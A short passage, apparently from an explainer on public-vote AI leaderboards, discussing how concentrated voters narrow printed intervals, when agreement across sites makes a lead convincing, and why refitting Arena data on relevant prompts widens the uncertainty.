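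The printed intervals may also be too narrow if a few people cast a large share of the votes, for the reason Steen and Markert's simulations showed. Leaderboards could help readers judge this by publishing the number of voters as well as votes.

Public votes are most convincing when they show a large difference under different conditions. Seedance and HappyHorse took the top two places on both video sites, even though the sites had different prompts and voters, so their lead over the other models tested on both is unlikely to be due to one group of voters. Neither site's votes could show which of the two was better for everyone.

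Arena releases part of its data, including the prompts, the pairs of models and the outcomes, so a researcher with a specific use in mind can refit the scores using only the prompts that resemble their own. This can sometimes give a more useful ranking than the published one, but the scores are less precise because they are based on fewer votes. If a tenth of Carbon's votes were on relevant prompts, its interval would grow from ±10 points to about ±32, wider than the gap between first and tenth place.
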